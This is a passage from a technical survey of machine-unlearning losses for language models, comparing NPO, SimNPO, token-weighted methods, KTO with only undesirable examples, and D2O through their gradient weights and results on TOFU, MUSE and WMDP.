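Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argue that the reference model makes NPO distribute its updates poorly across answers. An answer's weight depends on how far its probability has fallen from the reference model's, not on how likely it still is. For example, the original model might have memorised one fifty-token answer (log-probability −0.5) and never learned another (−50). Once NPO has pushed the memorised answer down to −50, its weight is 0.014 at $\beta=0.1$. The other answer is just as unlikely, but its weight is still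 1 if training hasn't changed its probability.

They tested this on TOFU's 5 percent task by training the original model on only half of the forget set and then unlearning both halves. NPO's forget quality was 0.47 on the half left out of the original training, but 0.00 on the memorised half.

NPO also did worse on short answers, with a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half of the forget set and 0.81 on the longer half. This looks like the opposite of the calculation above, but a rough model of training in the same paper reconciles them. Let $\bar p=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ be the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, starting near 1. The time NPO needs to halve it, counted as steps times step size, is about

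$$t=\frac{2^{\beta|y|}-1}{2\beta|y|^2}$$

While $\beta|y|$ is small, extra tokens enlarge the gradient, so longer answers fall faster. Fan, Liu and colleagues draw their conclusion from this case. Once $\beta|y|$ is large, the exponential dominates and longer answers fall more slowly. At $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives a time of 0.05 for 10 tokens, 0.04 for 23 tokens and 131 for 200 tokens. TOFU's answers are only a sentence or two long, but a passage from a book is long enough to be in the slow range.

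They also object that NPO begins as gradient ascent, with weight 1 on every answer. In their TOFU runs, most weights were still close to 1 during the first pass through the data, and model utility dropped more in the early passes than it did without a reference model.

### SimNPO

Setting the reference probability to 0 in NPO's weight leaves a constant, which brings back gradient ascent. Fan, Liu and colleagues instead took the reward from SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. The resulting loss is called SimNPO:

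$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

The margin $\gamma$ can make the loss stricter, but 0 gave the best balance in their tests. With $\gamma=0$, the loss on one answer is $(2/\beta)\log(1+\bar p^{\,\beta})$, which has a floor at 0. Its slope with respect to $\log\bar p$ is $2\bar p^{\,\beta}/(1+\bar p^{\,\beta})$. Since $\log\bar p$ is $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ divided by $|y|$, the chain rule gives

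$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The weight never exceeds $1/|y|$, and length enters only through that factor. If every token starts near certainty and its log-probability falls by 0.5, the other factor is 0.45 at $\beta=2.5$, whether the answer has 10 tokens or 200. The weight also differs between answers from the first step. At the same $\beta$, an answer with $\bar p=0.99$ starts at $0.99/|y|$, and one with $\bar p=0.3$ starts at $0.09/|y|$.

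SimNPO both drops the reference model and divides by answer length, and the division helps on its own. As $\beta$ approaches 0, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each answer's gradient divided by its length. When both methods were combined with a retain loss, this version had clearly better forget quality on TOFU than ordinary gradient ascent.

### A test with Markov chains

Fan, Liu and colleagues then built artificial data in which they could set length and memorisation directly. They used ten-state Markov chains, which are random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before it. The retain chains moved mostly among states 1 to 3, one group of forget chains among 4 to 6, and another among 7 to 9, with a 20 percent chance at each step of leaving the group's own states. A small GPT-2 model learned from 10,000 retain sequences and 5,000 from each forget group, then unlearned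 for 50 steps. The true transition probabilities are known, so the KL divergence between them and the model's predictions measures forgetting on the forget chains and damage on the retain chains.

In one experiment, sequences in the second forget group had 5 states, while all others had 20. The retrained model's divergence on the short sequences was 0.44, and NPO did more damage to the retain chains than SimNPO did in reaching that figure. In another experiment, all sequences had 20 states, but the original model had never trained on the second forget group. For the same damage to the retain chains, NPO left a wider gap between the two forget groups than SimNPO did.

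Both results are consistent with the diagnosis that effort is badly spread. They don't show that the reference model is the cause, because SimNPO both drops the reference model and divides by length. Fan, Liu and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for each method, and they leave theoretical guarantees for SimNPO to future work.

### SimNPO's results

The paper's main comparisons use a retain loss with both methods. They include TOFU and MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles or the Harry Potter books. MUSE scores how well a model answers questions about the forgotten and the retained text.

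| Measure | Original model | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 5%, forget quality | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| TOFU 5%, model utility | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| TOFU 10%, forget quality | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| TOFU 10%, model utility | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| MUSE News, forgotten text (lower is better) | 62.9 | 56.9 | 44.8 |
| MUSE News, retained text | 54.3 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| MUSE Books, retained text | 67.0 | 23.7 | 48.3 |

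The p-values on the 5 percent task, 0.79 and 0.99, exaggerate the gain in forget quality. With 200 questions, they correspond to largest gaps of about 0.065 and 0.044 between the cumulative distributions, and both pass the test easily. On the 10 percent task, SimNPO matched the original model's utility score of 0.62, but its replies about retained authors recovered only 54 percent of the correct wording, against 98 percent before unlearning. Higher scores on real authors and world facts offset that loss. The result on MUSE Books is more convincing, because SimNPO kept about twice as much of the retained knowledge as NPO.

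Removing hazardous knowledge reduced the model's general abilities more. On biosecurity questions from the WMDP benchmark, SimNPO and NPO both cut accuracy from 65 to 26 percent. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59 to 48 percent under SimNPO and to 44 percent under NPO.

Fan, Liu and colleagues also tried to undo the unlearning by fine-tuning each model on a fifth of the TOFU forget set for up to three passes. SimNPO's forget quality started higher than NPO's and declined more slowly. NPO was weakest when the relearning data were the shortest answers, as expected given that it forgets short answers poorly.

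### What SimNPO loses without a starting point

*Unlearning That Lasts* objects that SimNPO has no term to control how far the model moves from the original. In its experiments, models trained with SimNPO often drifted away from the original and lost much of their utility, even with a retain loss.

The objection is only partly fair as a comparison with NPO, because NPO's reference model doesn't keep the model from changing on other text either. But SimNPO doesn't measure how much an answer's likelihood has already changed. As *LACUNA* (2026) points out, its weight depends only on the current model's absolute likelihood. Some forget answers are stock sentences that are likely under any fluent model, including one that never saw the forget set. SimNPO keeps lowering their likelihood until they are unlikely in absolute terms.

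SimNPO can also give an answer too little weight. An answer with $\bar p=0.05$ starts with a weight of about $0.001/|y|$ at $\beta=2.5$, so SimNPO barely lowers its probability. Zhao and colleagues switched off SimNPO's forgetting term this way in their digit experiment. The right $\beta$ for SimNPO depends on how likely the answers are at the start, whereas NPO's weight starts at 1 regardless.

### Weighting tokens by the model's confidence

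Dividing by length still gives every token in an answer the same weight. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, weight each token separately. They trace gradient ascent's excess to the factor $1/p$ in $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$, where $p$ is a token's probability, and counteract it by multiplying each token's term by a power of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WGA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}p_t^{\,\alpha}\log p_t$$

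Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) weights each token by $p_t^{\,\alpha}$, a power of the token's probability. If training treats this weight as a constant, each step is $p_t^{\,\alpha}\nabla\log p_t$, which is the gradient of $p_t^{\,\alpha}/\alpha$. WGA then effectively minimises a loss with a floor at 0, and each token's weight shrinks as its probability falls, however long the answer is. On TOFU's 5 percent task, Wang, Zhou and colleagues used gradients to estimate how each step affected the forget set and other text. Gradient ascent harmed other text at least as much as it helped forgetting, while WGA did considerably less harm. They compare the mechanism to early stopping.

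A weight that follows confidence has an obvious weakness, since models are often most confident about grammar. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, labelled the important tokens in TOFU by hand and found that they tended to have low probability. Confidence weights, including those of NPO and SimNPO, favour the other tokens. Their compromise, SatImp, uses the weight

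$$p_t^{\,\beta_1}(1-p_t)^{\beta_2}$$

With the paper's settings of $\beta_1=5$ and $\beta_2=1$, the weight peaks at $p_t=5/6$ and falls to 0 at $p_t=0$ and $p_t=1$. In its comparison of weights computed per token, per answer and per batch, finer weights generally gave a better balance between forgetting and retention.

Whether SatImp beats NPO depends on what counts as forgetting. On TOFU's 10 percent task with Llama 2 7B, Yang, Wang and colleagues measured extraction strength, which is high if a model can complete an answer exactly from a short opening. On the forget set it was 0.095 after NPO and 0.015 after SatImp, and SatImp also scored slightly better on retained answers. But forget quality was 0.016 for NPO and about $10^{-18}$ for SatImp, so SatImp's model was nothing like one that had never seen the authors. They consider forget quality unsuitable because they want the content gone.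 For a harmful answer that is reasonable. For a request to remove someone's data, unusually low probabilities on exactly that data could reveal what was removed. (In the same runs SimNPO had lower forget quality than NPO on all three Llama tasks, contrary to the results of Fan, Liu and colleagues.)

### Sparing the ordinary words

Another approach is to decide beforehand which words to forget. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, had ChatGPT sort the words in each answer to be forgotten into unwanted and general ones. For texts too long to sort this way, they hid each word in turn from a small model, DistilBERT, and counted the word as general if the model could guess it.

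Restricting NPO to the unwanted words was not enough. Over ten passes on TOFU's 5 percent task, plain NPO reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11, and the restricted version still lost 74 percent of it. The general words became less likely even though the loss no longer mentioned them. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues therefore added a term that trains on the general words $G$. They also replaced NPO's log-probabilities for the unwanted words $U$ with logits $z$:

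$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|U|}\sum_{t\in U}\big(z_t^{\text{ref}}-z_t^{\theta}\big)\Big)-\sum_{t\in G}\log p_t\right]$$

With logits, the new term falls only when the unwanted token's own logit falls, so raising the scores of unrelated tokens no longer lowers the loss. Subtracting the same amount from every logit still lowers the loss, however, and leaves all probabilities unchanged. The TOFU results suggest that training did not rely on this uniform shift. On the 10 percent task, the method, called targeted preference optimization (TPO), preserved 70 percent of utility with a forget quality above 0.9 on Llama 2 7B.

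The results on MUSE News, with a retain loss, are less clear. TPO came much closer than NPO to the retrained model on a privacy score (−6 against 110, where 0 is ideal), which measures how easily an attacker can detect that the forgotten text was in the training data. But TPO removed less knowledge of that text, scoring 54.7 on questions about it, compared with 45.0 for NPO and 63.7 for the original model.

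Labelling by an outside model costs money and exposes the private text. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, learn the labels during unlearning instead. They count a token as specific to the forget set if the model can suppress it without doing worse on the retain set. A linear function of the model's internal state gives each token a score between 0 and 1. Training alternates between updating this function and updating the model, with a penalty that keeps the average score near a chosen level. They prove that an idealised version of the problem finds the right tokens if the two kinds are cleanly separable. The proof needs a forget loss with a floor, which rules out gradient ascent. They use

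$$p^{\beta}\log p$$

and this time the gradient also passes through the factor $p^\beta$. The loss is lowest at $p=e^{-1/\beta}$, not at 0. If a token falls below that probability, the gradient changes sign and training pushes it back up. This partly answers the objection from Mavrothalassitis and colleagues that probability 0 is the wrong target, although one target for every token is still crude.

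Yüce and colleagues ran an ablation on TOFU's 10 percent task, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, to separate the effects of token choice and loss shape. Another language model judged performance, and the score is the percentage of forget-set performance removed minus the percentage of retain-set performance lost.

| Tokens penalised | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-specific tokens, from reference labels | Gradient ascent | 39.5 |
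| All | WGA | 41.5 |
| Forget-specific tokens, from reference labels | $p^\beta\log p$ | 86.2 |

Gradient ascent improved little even with good labels, and adding a bounded loss also did little when the labels were missing. Confidence weighting was worse than chance at finding forget-specific tokens, giving a randomly chosen one a higher weight than a randomly chosen ordinary token only 33 percent of the time. The learned scores also helped the older losses. On RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, they raised NPO's score from 8.5 to 18.9 and SimNPO's from 22.1 to 37.8. These results are from single runs.

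### Preferring one distribution to another

Qin and colleagues trace NPO's weakness to the missing preferred answer. Good alternative answers are hard to write because the possibilities are endless, but at each position the model chooses from a finite vocabulary. Distribution preference optimization (DiPO) therefore builds a preferred and a dispreferred distribution over the next token. It copies the logits of the most likely tokens (the top 5 percent, for example) into a vector $m$ and sets the other entries to 0. With $z$ for the full vector of logits,

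$$\pi_f=\text{softmax}(z-\alpha m),\qquad \pi_m=\text{softmax}(z+\alpha m)$$

The distribution $\pi_f$ favours forgetting and $\pi_m$ favours remembering. Qin and colleagues write the loss with four KL divergences, but most of the terms cancel. What remains is DPO with average log-ratios in place of the log-ratios of two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DiPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t\sum_v\big(\pi_f(v)-\pi_m(v)\big)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big)\right]$$

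where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. On the retain set, the two distributions swap roles. The loss retains both the reference model and the sum over positions, so dependence on answer length remains.

On TOFU's 10 percent task, DiPO reached a forget quality of 0.86, against 0.45 for NPO with a retain loss, and a utility of 0.57 against 0.55. These are averages over five runs, each taken at the pass with the best forget quality. The gain doesn't come from the forget loss alone, because forget quality fell to 0.00003 when Qin and colleagues paired that loss with an ordinary retain loss. On MUSE News, DiPO preserved much more retained knowledge than NPO (51.5 against 40.5) but removed only slightly more of the forgotten knowledge (53.2 against 54.6, from an original 62.9).

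### CALIBURN and the value of each change

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, object that a frozen reference model becomes less informative as the trained model moves away from it. They replace the reference probability of each token with $1-\hat p_t$, where $\hat p_t$ is the current model's own probability for the token, treated as a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CALIBURN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t-\log\left(1-\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_t}{1-\hat p_t}\right)\right)\right]$$

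Apart from the division by length, the gradient weight on a token is

$$\beta\,\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\right)=\frac{\beta\,p_t^{\,\beta}}{p_t^{\,\beta}+(1-p_t)^{\beta}}$$

At $\beta=1$ this weight is $p_t$, the same as WGA's weight at $\alpha=1$. A larger $\beta$ makes the weight rise more steeply around $p_t=0.5$. With $\beta=4$, the weight is nearly 4 at $p_t=0.9$, 2 at 0.5 and 0.0006 at 0.1.

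Yang, Zhong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget the Harry Potter books without any retain data. Its score on questions about the books fell from 40.0 to 25.2 under NPO, 6.9 under SimNPO and 2.3 under CALIBURN. MMLU accuracy fell from 60.5 to 54.8, 51.8 and 52.2 respectively. The training passages were 2,048 tokens long, which may explain why the score on the books fell least under NPO. At $\beta=0.1$, NPO's weight on a passage of that length halves once each token has lost about half a percent of its probability.

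On WMDP's biosecurity questions, NPO reduced accuracy only from 63.7 to 62.7 percent, while CALIBURN reduced it to 28.4 percent. Fan, Liu and colleagues got accuracy down to 26 percent on the same test by using NPO with a retain loss and training the whole network, whereas Yang, Zhong and colleagues trained only selected layers.

CALIBURN's peak memory use was 12 percent lower than NPO's because CALIBURN needs no frozen reference model. NPO could save most of that memory too by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training starts.

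In another experiment, Yang, Zhong and colleagues removed one feature of CALIBURN at a time, using 132 short questions and answers about Harry Potter. The full method lowered the score from 40.0 to 0.7. The score fell only to 21.2 when a frozen reference model replaced the self-calibrated term, and only to 35.0 when a single weight per answer replaced the separate token weights. Both features helped, and removing the token weights did more harm. MMLU accuracy stayed between 59.1 and 60.3 percent in all three versions.

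## What happens when Kahneman-Tversky optimization sees only undesirable examples?

The gradient weights of NPO, SimNPO and CALIBURN grow with the probability of the dispreferred answer, while the weight in Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) peaks in the middle and shrinks on either side. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed the loss for data in which people mark single answers as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing two. It matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The loss still works mathematically if every label is "undesirable", and *CE-U* (2025) lists KTO beside NPO among the methods that can work with negative samples alone.

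### From gambles to a loss

KTO takes its name from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people judge an outcome $z$ as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point $z_0$. If $g=z-z_0$ is the gain, which is negative for a loss, its perceived value is

$$v=g^{\alpha}\ \text{ for gains},\qquad v=-\lambda\,|g|^{\alpha}\ \text{ for losses}$$

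In experiments with monetary gambles, the median values were $\alpha=0.88$ and $\lambda=2.25$, so a loss weighed more than twice as much as an equal gain.

Ethayarajh and colleagues put an answer's log-ratio $R$ in the place of money. The power function made training numerically unstable, so they replaced it with the sigmoid $\sigma$, which also flattens out far from the reference point. They also replaced $\lambda$ with separate weights for desirable and undesirable answers, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$:

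$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(R(y)-z_0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-R(y))) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights applies to $y$. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over the trained model's current answers. The difference $R(y)-z_0$ therefore compares $y$ with a typical current answer.

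Sampling answers to compute this average is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the training batch. They pair each prompt with the next example's answer (and the last prompt with the first answer) and average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs:

$$\hat z_0=\max\Big(0,\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\Big)$$

Using the matched answers would make $\hat z_0$ a worse estimate, because people often chose those answers as especially good or bad examples and their log-ratios are extreme. Training treats $\hat z_0$ as a constant, so no gradient flows through it.

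Removing the reference point had a modest effect in tests that used both desirable and undesirable examples. Accuracy fell from 53.5 to 49.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and from 52.6 to 49.0 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

### The gradient with undesirable answers alone

With only undesirable answers, the first case of $v$ never applies. Since $1-\sigma(t)=\sigma(-t)$, the loss becomes

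$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{U}}(\theta)=\lambda_U\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[s\big],\qquad s=\sigma(\beta(R(y)-z_0))$$

It lies between 0 and $\lambda_U$, whereas the NPO loss has a floor but no ceiling. The derivative of a sigmoid is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{U}}=\lambda_U\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\beta\,s(1-s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The product $s(1-s)$ is largest at $R=z_0$, where it equals one quarter. The table compares the gradient weights at $\beta=0.1$, with KTO's multiplied by $4/\beta$ so that all three methods start at 1.

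| Log-ratio $R$ | Gradient ascent | NPO | KTO, $z_0=0$ | KTO, $z_0=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +50 | 1 | 1.99 | 0.027 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| −50 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.0036 |

With $z_0=0$, the scaled KTO weight is NPO's weight, $2s$, multiplied by $2(1-s)$. This extra factor approaches 2 for suppressed answers and 0 for answers that have become much more likely. When $R$ is far below $z_0$, both methods' weights shrink like $e^{\beta R}$, so the argument for NPO's logarithmic drift should also apply to KTO.

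KTO hardly pushes on an answer that the model has come to favour strongly, as the top row of the table shows. This is less worrying for safety training than it looks, because $R$ measures the change since the reference model, not the answer's current probability. An answer that the original model had memorised starts at $R=0$ and gets the full weight. Its $R$ also can't rise far, since no probability exceeds 1 and $R$ is therefore at most $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Reaching $R=50$ requires an answer whose original probability was below $e^{-50}$.

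KTO's fading gradient matters more if the reference model is an earlier checkpoint that had not yet learned the unwanted text, because the unwanted answers then start with large positive log-ratios. NPO would lower their probability with up to twice the strength of gradient ascent, while KTO might barely change it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues see the fading gradient as an advantage because examples that conflict strongly with the model may be mislabeled. They also acknowledge the risk of ignoring examples that are hard to learn but necessary, and suggest using a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data to address it.

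### A drift brake that may not engage

A rising $z_0$ slows training on every answer whose log-ratio is at or below it. In the table, moving $z_0$ from 0 to 20 cuts the weight at $R=0$ by more than half and the weight at $R=-50$ by a factor of about seven. NPO has no similar effect because its weight on an answer depends only on that answer's own log-ratio. A rising $z_0$ can't pull the model back toward the reference model, though, because no gradient flows through $z_0$.

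With undesirable examples alone, the usual estimate of $z_0$ will probably stay at 0. The mismatched answers are then all undesirable too, and training that makes them unlikely after their own prompts will tend to make them unlikely after other prompts. Their average log-ratio therefore turns negative, and the maximum in the formula returns 0. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention that this effect can make the estimate too low even with mixed data. With the estimate stuck at 0, the model could drift a long way, even into gibberish, without changing the examples' weights. To limit the drift, the method would need to estimate it from some other set of answers.

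### The logarithmic version and its results on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues supplied such answers when they used KTO as a baseline for NPO. They also changed the shape of the loss. Written with the same $z_0$ as above, their version is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log\sigma(\beta(z_0-R(y)))\big]$$

$z_0$ was estimated by averaging the log-ratio over "I don't know" answers to the forget-set questions. If we again treat $z_0$ as a constant, the gradient weight is $2\sigma(\beta(R-z_0))$.

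This is NPO's weight with $R-z_0$ in place of $R$, so it no longer fades for favoured answers. At each step, the loss behaves like NPO with every reference probability multiplied by $e^{z_0}$. With $\beta=0.1$, NPO gives a forget answer at $R=-10$ a weight of 0.54. If "I don't know" has become $e^{15}$ times as likely, the modified loss gives that forget answer a weight of 0.15. If "I don't know" is no more likely than before, the two methods take the same step.

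The loss also closely resembles DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. DPO would raise the probability of that answer, while the modified KTO only uses it to set how strongly training lowers the probability of the undesirable answers.

It did poorly on TOFU. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues with Llama 2 7B, only NPO-based methods passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality on the 5 percent task. On the 10 percent task, KTO failed with and without a retain loss. Zhou and colleagues repeated the 5 percent task with the same modified loss on two models:

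| Model | Retain loss | Forget quality | Model utility | Original utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | No | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 7B | Yes | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

The larger model kept most of its utility but didn't come to resemble the retrained model. We would expect this if "I don't know" quickly became more likely and the threshold slowed the forgetting too early. With the same loss, the smaller model narrowly passed the forgetting test but lost all utility, so the threshold evidently did not protect it. Neither paper reports how the threshold changed during training, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

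These results may be weak evidence about the original sigmoid loss. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on both desirable and undesirable examples, switching to a logarithmic value function lowered accuracy from 53.5 to 42.5 percent on GSM8K and from 52.6 to 43.2 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. They also tried a value function that never flattens, which turns the undesirable branch into gradient ascent. Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard then fell to 6.1 percent, even though the data included desirable examples.

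### One desirable example in eleven is not zero

An experiment on Llama 7B suggests that KTO tolerates scarce desirable data. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded growing shares of the desirable answers and kept all the undesirable ones. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full set of pairs, even when they had discarded 90 percent of the desirable answers and only one remained for every ten undesirable ones.

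They compensated for the imbalance by raising the weight on desirable answers. For $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, they recommend

$$1\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\;\le\;\frac32$$

The run with one desirable answer per ten undesirable ones used weights of $\lambda_D=13.33$ for desirable answers and $\lambda_U=1$ for undesirable ones. The desirable answers were 9 percent of the data but carried 57 percent of the total weight. The experiment shows that a few desirable answers can replace many if they are weighted heavily, but it does not show that KTO works without any.

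With no desirable examples, the ratio is 0 whatever the weights, so nobody can follow the recommendation. The loss aversion that inspired the method also disappears, because the remaining weight $\lambda_U$ multiplies every gradient equally. The weight therefore acts like a change in the learning rate, which AdamW largely cancels.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on desirable answers alone, and it averaged 31.1 across six benchmarks, slightly above the 29.7 of ordinary fine-tuning. They report no matching run on undesirable answers alone, and published experiments of that kind seem to be rare. The tests on TOFU come closest, but they use the logarithmic loss. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the guide to a widely used implementation, mentions that some users have succeeded with only rejected answers, but gives no results. It advises a conservative learning rate.

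Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that too high a learning rate makes desirable answers less likely along with the undesirable ones. If the dataset has no desirable answers, the training log can't show this damage, and detecting it requires testing the model on other prompts.

### Do negative labels carry more information?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that training should rely mainly on negative labels. By this account, an "undesirable" label decisively rules out a region of possible answers, while a "desirable" label only weakly indicates one point in an endless space of human preferences. Each new prohibition shrinks the space of permitted answers and never reopens an excluded part, so after enough prohibitions almost anything left should be acceptable. Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's view of science, in which one counterexample refutes a general claim but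 no number of confirmations proves it.

The more surprising a label is, the more information it carries. If only one possible answer in a thousand is acceptable, an "undesirable" label provides about 0.001 bits and a "desirable" label about 10. But if 99 percent of a model's answers are already acceptable, "undesirable" provides 6.6 bits and "desirable" about 0.01. Cheng's claim is therefore plausible for correcting a good model's occasional failures, but not as a general rule about labels.

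The convergence argument also treats training as if it added rules to a list. A label applies to one answer, but how the network generalises determines which other answers also become less likely. Because all answers share the same parameters, suppressing one can make another more likely, including one that earlier training had suppressed. The answers that remain permitted may not be useful either. A blank reply contains no malware, invented citations or private data, and some models do give blank replies after gradient ascent. Cheng partly accepts this objection, saying that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples.

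Cheng also cites KTO as support, arguing that its loss-averse weighting reflects the greater information in negative labels. But KTO's default weights are equal, and the recommended range gives desirable answers at least as much total weight as undesirable ones. When Ethayarajh and colleagues halved the desirable weight $\lambda_D$ in their benchmark tests, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard dropped from 52.6 to 30.5 percent. Doubling it lowered accuracy less, to 45.3 percent. They suggest that heavier weights on undesirable answers may suit tasks such as preventing toxicity, where avoiding bad answers matters most.

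*MR-Align* (2025), which adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual, found a narrow optimum for the weight on negative examples. Raising the weight from 1 to 1.5 increased accuracy on one question-answering test from 36.3 to 37.3 percent, but raising it to 2 lowered accuracy to 31.7 percent. The range of weights the paper derives from the KTO recommendation implies about 2.25 positive examples per negative one. If so, the negatives still had less total weight than the positives when accuracy fell.

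Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems provides better evidence for Cheng. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training on only the wrong or only the right solutions often did about as well as training on both. Models trained only on wrong solutions generalised best to four other datasets and coped best with noise in the prompt. But they lost much more accuracy than models trained on right solutions when a limit of 8,192 tokens cut their answers short, because training on negative labels had not taught them to finish within the limit.

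## How does distributional dispreference optimization use the model's own answers?

Kahneman-Tversky optimization can work with few desirable examples. Distributional dispreference optimization (D2O) needs none from people, because it uses the model's own answers instead. For each prompt, the loss compares one dispreferred answer with several answers sampled from the model, called *anchors*. Training lowers the probability of the dispreferred answer and raises that of the anchors, which should keep the model fluent and useful.

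### Why leave out the preferred answers?

In safety datasets, even the preferred answer can be harmful. Duan and colleagues found that both answers are unsafe in 47.08 percent of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset in which people also marked each answer as safe or unsafe. Both are safe in 15.68 percent, and only the remaining 37.24 percent pair a safe preferred answer with an unsafe dispreferred one.

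The paper also reports how many of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF and HH were flagged by a toxicity classifier. The figures are about 34 percent for one dataset and 8 percent for the other, but a table gives the higher figure to HH, while the text gives it to PKU-SafeRLHF. The text is probably right. The classifier flagged 41 percent of all answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, so if it flagged only 8 percent of the preferred half, it must have flagged about 73 percent of the other half. That is unlikely, because it flagged only 47 percent of the answers that people had marked unsafe.

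That 47 percent also raises the question of whether the dispreferred answers are labeled correctly, since the classifier disagreed with the human label more than half the time. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study errors in the negative labels, but they argue that the requirement for a dispreferred answer is easier to meet, because it only has to contain some harm, while a good preferred answer should contain none.

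### The loss, term by term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\beta\bar R-\alpha R(y_l)$$

The margin $m$ has two terms. The first is $\beta$ times $\bar R$, the average log-ratio of the $K$ anchors $y_1,\dots,y_K$. The second is $\alpha$, another positive constant, times the log-ratio of the dispreferred answer $y_l$. If there is one anchor, one reference model and $\alpha=\beta$, the loss is the same as the DPO loss with the anchor as the preferred answer.

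The two log-ratios can use different reference models. The anchors' reference, $\pi_{r^-}$, should be relatively harmful, like the original model, while the dispreferred answer's reference, $\pi_{r^+}$, should be relatively harmless, like a checkpoint from the previous pass through the data. A harmless reference gives the dispreferred answer a low probability, which keeps its log-ratio high, so the push to lower the answer's probability fades later. The main experiments use the original model for both references to save memory.

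The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m)\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\alpha\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)\right]$$

The loss cannot go below 0. With a single reference model, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ starts at one half and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows.

Suppose that $\alpha=\beta=0.1$ and that training has lowered the dispreferred answer's log-ratio to −40. If the anchors' average log-ratio has risen to 10, the margin is 5 and the weight is 0.007. If the anchors' average has also fallen to −40, the margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5, so training continues to separate the dispreferred answer from the anchors. NPO would apply the same weight in both cases.

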